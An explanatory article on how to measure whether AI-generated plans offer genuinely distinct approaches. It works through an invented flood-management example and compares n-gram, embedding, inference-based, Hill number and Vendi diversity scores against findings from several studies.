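# Measuring whether a set of AI-generated plans offers genuinely distinct alternatives

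## What makes one plan a real alternative to another

AI language models can draft several plans for the same problem, together called a plan set, in seconds and leave a person to pick one. How much choice that person has depends on how much the plans really differ. This can be hard to judge by reading them, because a model can describe one idea in five ways that look like five ideas. Researchers have developed several ways to measure the difference. Most of the evidence comes from AI-written mathematics, code, stories and product ideas, where outputs are short and sometimes easy to check.

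Five near-copies of a plan give less choice than two different plans because the copies tend to succeed or fail together. If each approach to a problem has a 30% chance of being unworkable, five versions of one approach still leave about a 30% chance of having nothing usable. Two approaches that fail independently reduce that chance to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Real plans rarely fail independently, so the actual gain is smaller. Near-copies also don't help a person who dislikes the idea they share.

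In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether covering more solution methods helps in mathematics. They built sets of candidate solutions that had the same size and the same expected quality per solution but covered different numbers of methods. They then scored each set with standard techniques for getting one answer from many attempts, such as taking the most common answer. Sets that covered more methods did better with all three models tested. However, when the researchers trained a model to look for several methods, its accuracy rose mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

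### A town on a flooding river

Consider an invented case. A town floods every few years, and its council asks an AI system for options. The system returns five plans.

| Plan | How it would work | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the levee | A higher earth bank keeps the river out | Barrier |
| Build a flood wall | A wall along the bank keeps the river out | Barrier |
| Deploy temporary barriers | Crews put up panels before a flood and keep the river out | Barrier |
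| Dig an upstream retention basin | The basin holds floodwater above the town and releases it slowly | Storage |
| Install pumps | Pumps remove water that collects inside the town | Removal |

A plan's approach is the mechanism by which it would reach its goal. Two plans with the same mechanism share an approach, even if they are worded differently. The council has five plans but three approaches, because the levee, the wall and the temporary barriers all keep water out with a barrier. The pumps are a separate approach because, as the National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) explains, a levee can trap storm water on the town's side, and that water can cause a flood.

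All five plans assume that the houses stay where they are. None of them proposes buying out homes, raising houses, providing insurance, improving warnings or doing nothing. Apart from doing nothing, these are ordinary tools of flood management, and the National Research Council lists them alongside levees, floodwalls and dams.

### Levels of difference

Plans can differ in wording, content, approach, consequences and frame. Content is exactly what gets done, where, when and at what cost. A frame is how a plan defines the problem: what is wrong, for whom, who can act and what counts as success. Two plans that differ in one of these ways don't necessarily differ in any other.

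"Raise the levee by a metre" and "add a metre of height to the existing embankment" differ only in wording. Researchers call this surface diversity, a term that also covers variation in notation, layout or style. "Build a concrete wall along the river beside the town" and "build a concrete wall across the river above the town" share most of their words but describe different plans. The first is a flood wall, which keeps water out of the streets, and the second is a dam, which stores water upstream.

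Software has trouble with pairs like these. It commonly compares texts through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of the gap between two lists is cosine distance, which is near zero for texts the model treats as alike. Lee and colleagues give an example with three solutions to one mathematics problem. Solutions A and B both rely on the discriminant, a quantity that shows how many solutions a quadratic equation has, but they do the algebra differently. Solution C uses another method but shares much of its notation with B. Cosine distance and a simpler measure of overlapping word sequences both put A and B further apart than B and C, which is the wrong order for counting distinct methods.

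*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) also found a difference in text distance without a difference in the number of ideas. The study compared people solving programming problems with and without a language model. The mean pairwise distance between solutions was 44.9% lower when people had the model's help, but the researchers counted the same number of unique ideas overall in both conditions. People with the model's help had slightly more distinct ideas on system design problems, 13 against 11, and slightly fewer on algorithmic ones.

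Content can vary while manner stays much the same. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written comments on proposed US federal rules, compares those comments with ones that people submitted. The AI comments matched the human ones far better on style and on framing devices, such as an appeal to a statute's intended purpose, than on content. Only 21–33% of the AI's claims made a point that a real commenter had also made. Another 55–63% were on the same topic as a real claim but made a point that no commenter had made. A reader who judged the comments by their manner would therefore have greatly overestimated how much they agreed in substance. However, the benchmark compares AI with people, not plans within one set, and it uses "framing" to mean a device of argument, which is narrower than a frame in the sense above.

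Differences in approach are harder to pin down than differences in wording, because someone has to decide how large a difference counts. Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set the problem up, or the viewpoint they take (coordinates instead of pure geometry, say). They had pairs of annotators with engineering-related degrees judge 80 pairs of correct solutions, and the annotators agreed on 80% of them. That is decent agreement, but trained readers with a written definition still disagreed on one pair in five. Agreement would probably be lower for town plans, which are messier than algebra. A council member who cares mainly about permanence might well object to counting temporary panels and a levee as the same approach.

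At larger scale, researchers often use a model judge to do the sorting. A model judge is a language model prompted to compare, sort or grade outputs. The results then depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) told its judge to count an answer as a distinct approach only if it used a recognizably different core method, such as another algorithm or proof strategy. Differences in wording, formatting or variable names did not count, and neither did different final answers from the same method.

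A plan's consequences are what would happen if someone carried it out. Raising the levee and raising the houses are different approaches that both keep the living rooms dry in a moderate flood, but their consequences differ in a bigger one. The National Research Council compares two homes, one behind a levee built for a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year and one whose first floor stands at that flood's level. If higher water comes over the levee, the home behind it may suffer serious damage, while the raised home may suffer only minor damage. Plans can also share an approach and differ in their consequences. A permanent wall and temporary barriers both hold back water, but only the barriers depend on a timely forecast and on crews turning up.

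Two plans can have different frames even if they propose the same physical work. One plan might propose a flood wall to protect property values and another the identical wall to protect lives. The council would judge the first by insured losses and the second by how many people remain in danger, and it might rank them differently against a warning system that saves lives but no buildings. In the council's actual set, the levee and the retention basin differ in approach but share a frame in which the river is the problem, engineers do the work, and success means dry streets. A buyout has a different frame, in which the problem is that the houses are in the wrong place.

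The levels sometimes agree. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) asked three language models for short stories, marketing slogans and unusual uses of everyday objects, and compared the results with what people had written unaided. Measured by embeddings, the models' outputs were more alike than the human ones. They were also more alike when the researchers compared stories by plot, slogans by phrase template and object uses by underlying concept. The embedding result was therefore correct in direction for these tasks, but the separate comparisons were needed to confirm it.

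### Why grades for single plans miss it

Whether a plan is distinct depends on the other plans in the set. A buyout would add a great deal to the council's five plans but almost nothing to a set that already contained two buyouts. Grading plans one at a time cannot measure this. Suppose an expert gives each of the council's five plans 8 out of 10. Five copies of the levee plan would also earn five 8s, so no average, minimum or ranking of the grades can distinguish the two sets.

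*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that humans and AI produced the same number of product ideas that were above the median on both novelty and people's intent to buy. But the ideas GPT-4 produced without examples were significantly more similar to one another than the human ideas were. The researchers also flattened the embeddings of 200 human and 200 AI ideas onto a map of 35 squares. The human ideas reached 20 squares and the AI ideas 16, though a gap of four squares on a flattened map is weak evidence by itself.

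Azad and Baten call the general problem an "evaluation blind spot": a model can improve each person's output while making the outputs as a whole more redundant. They are concerned with many people using one model, but the same reasoning applies to one person with five drafts. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The models gave Euclid's classical proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. Grading each answer separately would miss this repetition, because each proof is correct.

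Public planners ran into the same issue well before AI. The geographer Gilbert White wrote a doctoral dissertation on floods in the 1940s. In an interview for the US Army Corps of Engineers, USACE's *Gilbert F. White*, he described its main idea as "canvassing the whole range of alternatives" and then estimating what would follow from each, alone or in combination. The Corps now works under a rule that applies to the set. According to the eCFR's *§ 234.8 Final array of alternatives*, in the text of July 2026, its final list must include:

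- no action
- a nonstructural alternative
- a nature-based alternative
- an environmentally preferred alternative
- one that seeks the greatest net public benefit
- one that is locally preferred

No single plan could satisfy or break such a rule on its own merits. The rule is also looser than it looks, because one plan may fill several of the six places.

The council's five plans would fall short because doing nothing is not among them. Whether they also lack a nonstructural alternative depends on the definition. *Nonstructural Flood Mitigation*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, defines nonstructural measures as those that reduce damage without significantly altering the flooding itself. By that definition, all five plans are structural. But 2019 slides from the Corps's own National Nonstructural Committee list barriers, including temporary ones, as nonstructural measures.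 By that classification, the temporary barriers might count as the nonstructural alternative, and the set would appear more varied even though three of its plans still relied on a barrier to keep water out.

### Why only valid plans count

Approach-level diversity means variation in approach among plans that would each work. An unworkable plan, such as freezing the river solid every spring, would differ from the other five at every level and raise most measures of variety, but it would give the council no more choice. Kirsten and colleagues apply a similar condition by measuring how much of the space of valid answers a model covers, so random noise and fabricated answers don't count as breadth.

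For code, checking validity is fairly easy. *DivAlgo* (2026) had models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and measured the variety of algorithms among the correct solutions only. It also raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, on three of the models. Going from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the diversity measure by about 1, and going on to 1.2 added about 0.5. The benefit was uneven because weaker models produced fewer correct solutions than stronger ones. More randomness increases variety partly by making solutions less likely to be correct, and a measure that ignored correctness would have shown only the increase in variety.

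The choice of what to count can reverse a conclusion. Post-training takes a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that every post-training method in the study raised scores on a measure that combines difference in meaning with validity, compared with models without post-training. Lee and colleagues held the number of correct solutions fixed and found fewer approaches after a form of post-training that rewards right answers. In the smaller of their two models, 16 correct solutions covered about 2.3 approaches before that training and 1.8 after it.

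These findings are compatible. The 2025 study also found that models tuned on people's preferences repeated themselves more within their high-quality outputs than models trained only on example answers did, but the preference-tuned models produced so many more good outputs that total variety was still higher. A council that already has five workable plans is in the situation Lee and colleagues measured. It doesn't benefit from a higher yield of good drafts, and each duplicate leaves it with one fewer option.

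Plans have no answer key, so someone has to decide what "would work" means, and that decision can exclude a real alternative before any comparison starts. If the council accepts only plans that keep the river out of the town, it will reject a buyout no matter how many people the buyout would move out of danger. The levee and the buyout could both pass if the test were whether a plan reduces flood harm, and the council could then weigh the difference between them.

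## Comparing plans by their text, and why varied wording overstates difference

Once the council has decided which plans would work, the easiest way to check whether they differ is to compare their texts with software, because nobody has to define what counts as an approach first. Most methods calculate a distance for each pair of texts, and the average over all pairs usually serves as the set's score. However, these distances depend heavily on wording, and a language model can reword a plan in many ways without changing its substance.

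### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Build a concrete wall" contains three runs of two words, or bigrams: "build a", "a concrete" and "concrete wall". N-gram distance is the share of n-grams that two texts don't have in common:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (n-grams found in both texts) ÷ (n-grams found in either text)

It is 0 for texts with identical n-grams and 1 for texts that share none. Take three short flood plans:

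- Plan A: Build a concrete wall along the river beside the town.
- Plan B: Build a concrete wall across the river above the town.
- Plan C: Protect the town with a concrete floodwall on the near bank.

A and C describe the same flood wall and B describes a dam, but comparing their bigrams puts A further from C than from B. A and B have nine bigrams each and share five, which leaves 13 distinct bigrams between them and a distance of 1 − 5/13, or 0.62. C has ten bigrams and shares only "the town" and "a concrete" with A, which leaves 17 distinct bigrams and a distance of 1 − 2/17, or 0.88.

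Distinct-n works on a whole set at once. It pools the n-grams from every text and asks how many are different:

distinct-n = (different n-grams in the set) ÷ (all n-grams in the set, counting repeats)

For bigrams, the pair A and C scores 17/19 (0.89), and the pair A and B scores 13/18 (0.72). A council that chose the higher-scoring pair would keep two descriptions of the wall and discard the dam.

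Length also affects distinct-n. Long texts repeat common phrases such as "of the", so the score tends to fall as texts get longer, even if their ideas are just as varied. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, deal with this by drawing the same number of n-grams, 40,000, from each collection they compare. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a formula instead. It divides the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws would produce:

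expected number = V × (1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)^G)

G is the number of n-grams in the set, and V is the number of possible n-grams, which the study sets at the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power n. For bigrams in a set of plans, this correction has almost no effect. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows ten billion bigrams, so 5,000 random draws would almost never include a repeat, and the expected number of distinct bigrams is still about 5,000. Comparing plans of similar length is simpler.

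Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how much of a text's wording also appears in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each plan in turn as the text and all the other plans as the references, and then takes the average:

self-BLEU = average, over all plans, of BLEU(plan, the other plans)

A high self-BLEU score means repetition, so researchers often report one minus self-BLEU as diversity. BLEU counts matching runs of words, so rewording a plan raises this diversity score just as it raises n-gram distance.

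### Comparing meanings

Embeddings are meant to solve the problem of synonyms. A good embedding model should place "concrete wall along the river" and "floodwall on the near bank" close together although they share few words. The distance between two texts with embeddings a and b is:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if the embeddings were (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, so the distance would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

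Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, take a different route. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their method runs an inference model on every pair of texts in both directions and adds up the results:

score = (number of contradictions) − (number of entailments)

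Neutral pairs count as zero. A second version weights each contradiction or entailment by the probability that the model assigns to it.

The score was designed for replies in a conversation, where agreeing and disagreeing are different options. With plans, it can rate two versions of the same approach as more diverse than two different approaches. "Raise the levee by one metre" and "raise the levee by two metres" contradict each other if each is the whole plan, so labelling them by hand gives a score of 2. "Raise the levee by one metre" and "buy out the houses nearest the river" are neutral, because a town could do both, so they score 0. An actual inference model might label these pairs differently, but the problem would remain because good alternatives are often compatible.

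### Early tests against human judgment

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran an early systematic test of such measures. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different in content as possible, and then to pick one and rephrase it five times without changing its content. In one rephrased set, the question is what someone missed in the first 20 minutes, and every reply is some version of "not much".

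This gave 100 varied sets and 100 reworded sets for each of three tasks. A useful measure should give the varied sets higher scores. For each measure, Tevet and Berant looked for the cutoff that best separated the two groups. They chose it on the same data, which slightly overstates every measure's accuracy. Other people also rated the sets for diversity. Guessing which group a set belonged to would be right half the time.

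| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Cosine distance between sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did much better than word counts and came close to people on the replies. Distinct-n did badly partly because it gave nearly every set a high score. The same thing happens with newer models. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a model judge graded the diversity of sets of ten creative responses on a five-level scale. The n-gram scores were already near their ceiling for sets the judge placed at level 2 or 3, while embedding distance kept rising across all five levels.

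Tevet and Berant also tested responses that a language model wrote at different temperatures. Distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79 on the three-word prompts (1 would be a perfect match in order). They conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and has less effect on its content. Someone who raises the temperature to get a wider choice of plans, and then checks the result with distinct-n, will probably see a much higher score whether or not the plans contain any new ideas.

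Human ratings have problems too. In pilot runs, people marked a varied set down if its responses were poor, so Tevet and Berant had raters score the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when rating variety. People in the pilots also struggled to judge sets of more than ten responses.

Stasaski and Hearst tried their inference score on the replies from the content test. The version weighted by confidence had a correlation of 0.62 with whether the workers had aimed for variety, compared with 0.59 for sentence embeddings and 0.63 for human ratings. The margins of error overlap, so none of the three is clearly better. When they counted neutral pairs as different, the correlation dropped to 0.24 on the content test but rose on the temperature test, which suggests that neutral pairs mostly reflect wording.

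The number of entailments had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings of diversity, and the number of contradictions had one of 0.46, so repetition was a stronger indicator of rated diversity than disagreement. That is mildly encouraging for plans, because two drafts that entail each other are probably duplicates, even if a contradiction means little.

### What an embedding picks up

An embedding model can represent meaning, style or a mixture of the two, and the choice of model can determine the result. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 human essays with about 800 AI essays on the same topics, using one embedding model for meaning and another for style.

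| Average cosine distance between essays | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning embeddings | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style embeddings | 0.348 | 0.089 |

By meaning, the two collections were equally varied. By style, the human essays were almost four times as far apart. (The rows come from different models, so comparing a number in one row with a number in the other tells you nothing.)

The tie in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Each average covers a whole collection of essays on several topics, and essays on different topics will be far apart whoever wrote them. This could easily hide a difference between human and AI essays on any one topic. A plan set has only one topic, so the council needs a comparison within a single topic.

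Few embeddings separate meaning from style cleanly. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from ideas for fitness products. Two people proposed nearly the same idea: one suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily, and the other suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and named some. The cosine distance between their ideas was 0.63. Two AI ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, were only 0.29 apart, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Deng and colleagues argue that earlier studies may therefore have exaggerated how much less varied AI ideas are than human ones.

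The fruit example is a clear error, but the kettlebell example is more debatable. If an approach is the mechanism by which a product makes people fitter, then two pieces of equipment that track exercise and report it to an app arguably share an approach, and the small distance is about right. If the buyer cares whether they will be lifting or skipping, the distance is too small. We can't tell from the embedding which of these matters.

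Long plans cause another problem, because most embedding models accept only a limited amount of text and cut off the rest. If every plan opens with two pages about the river, the software may compare only five descriptions of the river. The emb-diversity tool can avoid this by splitting a long text into chunks and combining their embeddings, but there is little evidence on how well distances work for texts that long. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures, but only on simulated data and single sentences from Wikipedia. Even in those tests, some measures behaved differently when they swapped one meaning-based embedding model for another.

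### Tests on different approaches to one problem

Tevet and Berant asked whether measures can distinguish different content from reworded content. The council's question is harder because its plans all address the same flood and differ in how they would deal with it. In the closest test, Lee and colleagues compared text distances with people's judgments of whether two correct mathematical solutions took the same approach.

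Two approaches counted as different if they differed meaningfully in tools, setup or viewpoint. For each of 20 problems, Lee and colleagues picked four pairs of solutions, two that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought didn't. Two of 17 annotators then labelled each of the 80 pairs without seeing the researchers' labels. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs overall, but the rate was 91% in algebra and only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Two people flipping coins would agree about 50% of the time. The researchers resolved the disagreements themselves and used the resulting labels as the standard.

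Bigram distance and cosine distance both departed from that standard. They were high for some pairs with the same approach and low for some pairs with different approaches. Lee and colleagues trace this to two causes.

One is shared scaffolding, the material most correct solutions contain regardless of approach: the restated problem, the routine setup, and the answer format. To measure it, they calculated, for each word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to that problem that also used the word, then averaged the shares. The median across problems was 61.2%. On problems with more overlap than that, both distances were much worse at telling same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs. With 20 problems, though, each half of this comparison contains only about ten.

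AI-written plans may well have even more scaffolding, because a model often uses the same template for every plan. Suppose two plans have 100 bigrams each and share 60 of them because both describe the town and its budget. Even if they share nothing else, their distance is only 1 − 60/140, or 0.57. Two write-ups of the same levee could easily have a greater distance if they described the town in different words.

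The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach. Some rewrites changed only local wording or notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, while others also changed the presentation, for instance by condensing a long explanation. The light rewrites alone moved same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs, and the heavier rewrites added little to that distance.

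The main reason to distrust a high text distance between plans is that varied wording alone can produce it. This can happen without anyone gaming the measure, because asking a model for "five different plans" encourages it to vary the wording.

### Telling three approaches from two

Lee and colleagues then tested whether text measures can rank whole sets. They compared pairs of sets, each containing four correct solutions, in which one set covered one more approach than the other. They recorded how often a measure scored the broader set higher. People couldn't label enough solutions, so a model judge sorted them by approach. The solutions came from three language models.

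The test had three tiers: one approach against two, two against three, and three against four. Besides n-gram distance, self-BLEU and cosine distance, the researchers tried two measures made for mathematics. One measures the share of different equations. The other has a language model break each solution into steps and compares the embeddings of the steps.

All five measures did well at telling sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. The pattern held with four other embedding models, with sets of six, and on a harder collection of olympiad problems.

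Some of this drop comes from arithmetic. A set of four solutions contains six pairs, and Lee and colleagues spread the solutions as evenly as possible over the approaches.

| Comparison | Different-approach pairs in the narrower set | Different-approach pairs in the broader set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

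In the easiest comparison, the more diverse set has four more pairs of plans with different approaches than the other set. In the remaining comparisons, it has only one more. Average distance would still rank the sets correctly every time if each same-approach pair scored 0 and every other pair scored 1. But if differences in wording change the distances enough, they will outweigh the effect of a single pair.

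The same thing would happen to the council. Its five plans already cover three approaches, and it can see without software that this is better than five levees. It needs to know whether a sixth draft adds a fourth approach, and the measures were weak at that kind of comparison.

Lee and colleagues also checked single pairs to see whether averaging was the cause. Cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three models, and n-gram distance was the strongest for two of them. This reverses Tevet and Berant's ranking, probably because their varied responses differed in subject, which embeddings capture well. Solutions to one problem share a subject, so their embeddings may differ less.

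The step-by-step measure did no better than counting shared bigrams, which is discouraging for the idea of having a model summarize each plan before comparing them. Summarizing might remove some of the padding, but the summaries still have their own wording.

### Whether plans behave like mathematics

Mathematics is convenient for these tests because software can check the answers and the approaches have names. A text measure may separate a buyout plan from a levee plan more easily than it separates two kinds of algebra, because the plans use different vocabulary (appraisals and relocation, or soil and drainage). But plans are also longer, share more background, and often combine approaches, which could make them harder to separate. For example, a plan that raises the levee and also buys out ten houses doesn't fit under a single approach in a table of distances.

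The evidence outside mathematics is mixed. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) examines five tasks: designing molecules, repairing code, finding bugs, diagnosing patients and searching for evidence. Each task has a fixed rule for when two valid results count as the same. For example, two working repairs are the same if they change the same set of functions. The researchers ran four models under different settings and found that simple measures of how much the outputs varied did not reliably identify the settings that produced the most distinct useful results.

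*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports more favourable results for embeddings, on material closer to plans. Five experts compared sets of open-ended proposals and said which was more diverse. Average cosine distance agreed with them in 81% of comparisons, and the best of three embedding-based measures agreed in 87%.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The experts were judging diversity in general, which includes differences in topic and emphasis as well as mechanism. Agreement also depends on how far apart the compared sets are, as the tiered test showed. The council can probably use embeddings to detect that one batch of drafts is much narrower than another, but it has much less reason to trust them for judging whether two particular drafts are the same plan.

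### When distance falls but ideas don't

Text measures can also make a set look narrower than it is. The wall and the dam are an invented example, and the solutions that share notation but not a method are a real one. The programming experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* is weak evidence of the same problem. Average distance fell with a model's help while the number of unique ideas stayed equal, but the two results cover different tasks.

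| Tasks | Change in average distance with AI help | Unique ideas without help | Unique ideas with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 44.9% lower | 9 | 6 |
| System design | 15.0% higher (not significant) | 11 | 13 |

The fall in distance occurred only on algorithmic tasks, where the number of ideas also fell. On design tasks, both rose. None of the differences in idea counts was statistically significant. The equal count of 18 ideas in each condition combines the two kinds of task, although the subtotals add up to 20 and 19.

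The researchers don't treat the embedding result as a mistake. They argue that people who had a model's help clustered around a few dominant strategies, which a count of ideas doesn't show. Suppose ten programmers use five ideas. If two people use each idea, 40 of the 45 pairs of solutions differ in idea. If six people use one idea and the other four have one each, only 30 pairs differ. The count is five in both cases, but the average distance is a quarter lower in the second, assuming that all differing pairs are equally far apart and matching pairs are identical.

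Format may also have played a part. Across both kinds of task, 7 of the 40 solutions written without help were pseudocode or plain English, and only 19 ran without errors. With help, none were pseudocode or plain English, and 35 ran. The researchers left incorrect solutions out of the distance comparison, but a sound idea in plain English could stay in. They chose an embedding model that should place code close to a description of the same code. Where it failed to, the unassisted solutions would have looked more varied than they were, just as two differently worded descriptions of one flood wall do.

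For a council choosing among five drafts, the count is the more useful of the two figures. Clustering matters when many people each take the first answer they get, but a council that sees the whole set can pick the one buyout as easily as any of the four levees, provided it notices the buyout.

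## Scoring a whole set of plans

Five plans form ten pairs, so software that compares plans two at a time gives the council ten distances. Judging whether one set of plans is more varied than another requires combining each set's distances into a single score. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same sets differently even when every distance is correct.

To see what the formulas do by themselves, suppose the distances are perfect. Two flood plans have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0 if they share an approach, and a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1 if they don't. The council has three barrier plans, one storage plan and one removal plan.

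| Score | Value for the council's five plans |
|---|---|
| Mean distance between pairs | 0.70 |
| Smallest distance | 0 |
| Mean similarity to the centroid | 0.66 |
| Number of approaches | 3 |
| Effective number (Hill number of order 1, or Vendi score) | 2.59 |

### Mean, minimum and centroid

Three of the ten pairs match and seven don't, so the mean distance is 0.70. The mean is easy to calculate, but as *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) points out, it stays within an interval such as 0 to 1 however many items there are. Suppose the council receives five more drafts: three buyouts, a warning system and an insurance scheme. The number of approaches doubles from three to six, but the mean distance rises only from 0.70 to 0.87.

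The smallest distance is 0 as soon as any two plans match. It therefore detects duplicates well but is a poor score for anything else, because a set of five copies of the levee plan gets 0, and so does a set of four different approaches plus a copy of one of them.

The centroid is the average of all the embeddings in the set. Researchers average the plans' cosine similarities to it, and a lower average means more variety. This score adds little information to the mean distance between plans. If all the embeddings have length 1, the square of the score equals the mean similarity over all pairs, including each plan paired with itself. For the council, 11 of the 25 entries in the similarity table are 1, so the score is the square root of 11/25, or 0.66. The centroid score and the mean distance therefore always rank sets of the same size in the same order.

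### Hill numbers

The number of different approaches is 3, and it would still be 3 if the council had 98 levee plans, one basin plan and one pump plan. This count suits someone who will pick a single plan, but it doesn't measure repetition, and one wrongly sorted plan can change it by one.

Ecologists deal with the same problem when a forest has many oaks and few elms. They use Hill numbers, which take the share p of each group and a setting q, called the order:

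Hill number of order q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

At order 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the formula uses the limit instead, which is the exponential of the entropy:

Hill number of order 1 = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

The council's shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their entropy is 0.95, which gives an effective number of exp(0.95), or 2.59. This means the set is as varied as one with 2.59 equally common, wholly different approaches. This effective number has order 1, and higher orders give common groups more weight. According to *Spread* (2012), order 0 is the number of groups, and infinite order is one divided by the largest share. For the council, orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity give 3, 2.59, 2.27 and 1.67.

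Effective numbers, unlike the mean, let us say that one set is "twice as varied" as another. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls the relevant property the replication principle. Under this principle, combining equally large copies of a community multiplies its diversity by the number of copies, provided the copies have no species in common. The council's enlarged set of ten plans scores 5.17, exactly double the original set's score.

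Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used the order-1 version for this reason. They split answers from 27 language models into 70 million factual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and scored the groups. A plain count would have given a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears a thousand times, and entropy by itself is logarithmic, so doubling it does not mean doubling the variety.

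### The Vendi score

Hill numbers require someone to sort the plans into groups first. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a version that works directly from similarities. Put the similarity of every pair of plans into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. Then find the eigenvalues λ of the result and treat them as Hill numbers treat shares:

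Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …))

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction of variation. With a suitable similarity function, such as cosine similarity, the eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1. When plans fall into clean groups, each group is one direction, and its eigenvalue is its share of the set. The council's eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so its Vendi score is again 2.59. The score ranges from 1, for identical plans, to n, for n plans with nothing in common.

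The difference from the mean appears when similarities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one set has two pairs of identical plans, and the pairs have nothing in common. Another set has four different plans, each at a distance of 0.6 from every other.

| Set | Mean distance | Smallest distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Four different plans | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.26 |

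The mean ranks the set with duplicates first because four of its six pairs are as far apart as possible, which outweighs the zero distances of the other two. In the Vendi calculation, when n plans all have the same similarity s to one another, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the others are all (1 − s)/n. The second set has four plans with a similarity of 0.4, so one eigenvalue is 0.55 and the other three are 0.15.

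Friedman and Dieng found the same failure in real data. They scored 2,500 molecules from each of several generators, one of which had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. That generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score.

Their test on image captions used five captions per photograph, which is closer to the size of a plan set. Captions by five people averaged 4.88 out of a possible 5, which Friedman and Dieng interpret as almost completely dissimilar. However, the similarity function only compared runs of words, so the high score means that people worded their captions differently. They were all describing the same photograph and may have noticed the same things in it.

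### What critics found

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) sets three conditions for a score that compares sets of equal size. The score should rise when a pair moves further apart and nothing else changes, rise when a new item replaces a duplicate, and never jump because of a tiny change in distance. None of the 14 existing measures checked in the paper meets all three. Mean pairwise distance fails the second, and the Vendi score fails the first two.

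In their Vendi example, the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916 when one of three points moves away from both of the others. One of the similarities in that example is negative, which is rare for text embeddings, but the score can also move the wrong way when all similarities are positive or zero. Suppose plan A raises the levee, plan B buys out homes and plan C does some of each, with a similarity of 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B. If the similarity between A and B rises from 0 to 0.2, the Vendi score rises from 2.11 to 2.18, although the plans have become more alike. This happens because A and B together account for less of C when they overlap, so C adds more to the score. The effect is small, but it makes a difference of a few hundredths of a point a poor basis for choosing between two sets, especially when some plans are combinations of others.

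Mironov and Prokhorenkova also built two scores that do meet their conditions. Both are fast enough for five plans but too slow for large collections. One adds up the greatest distance between any two plans, the greatest product of distances among any three, and so on up to the whole set. It still ranks the two identical pairs in the table above first, at 1.0 against 0.86, though I would have expected it to handle the duplicates. A variant that uses the geometric mean of the distances instead of their product also meets the conditions, but it reverses the order, at 1.0 against 1.8. So the conditions alone don't determine which set is more varied.

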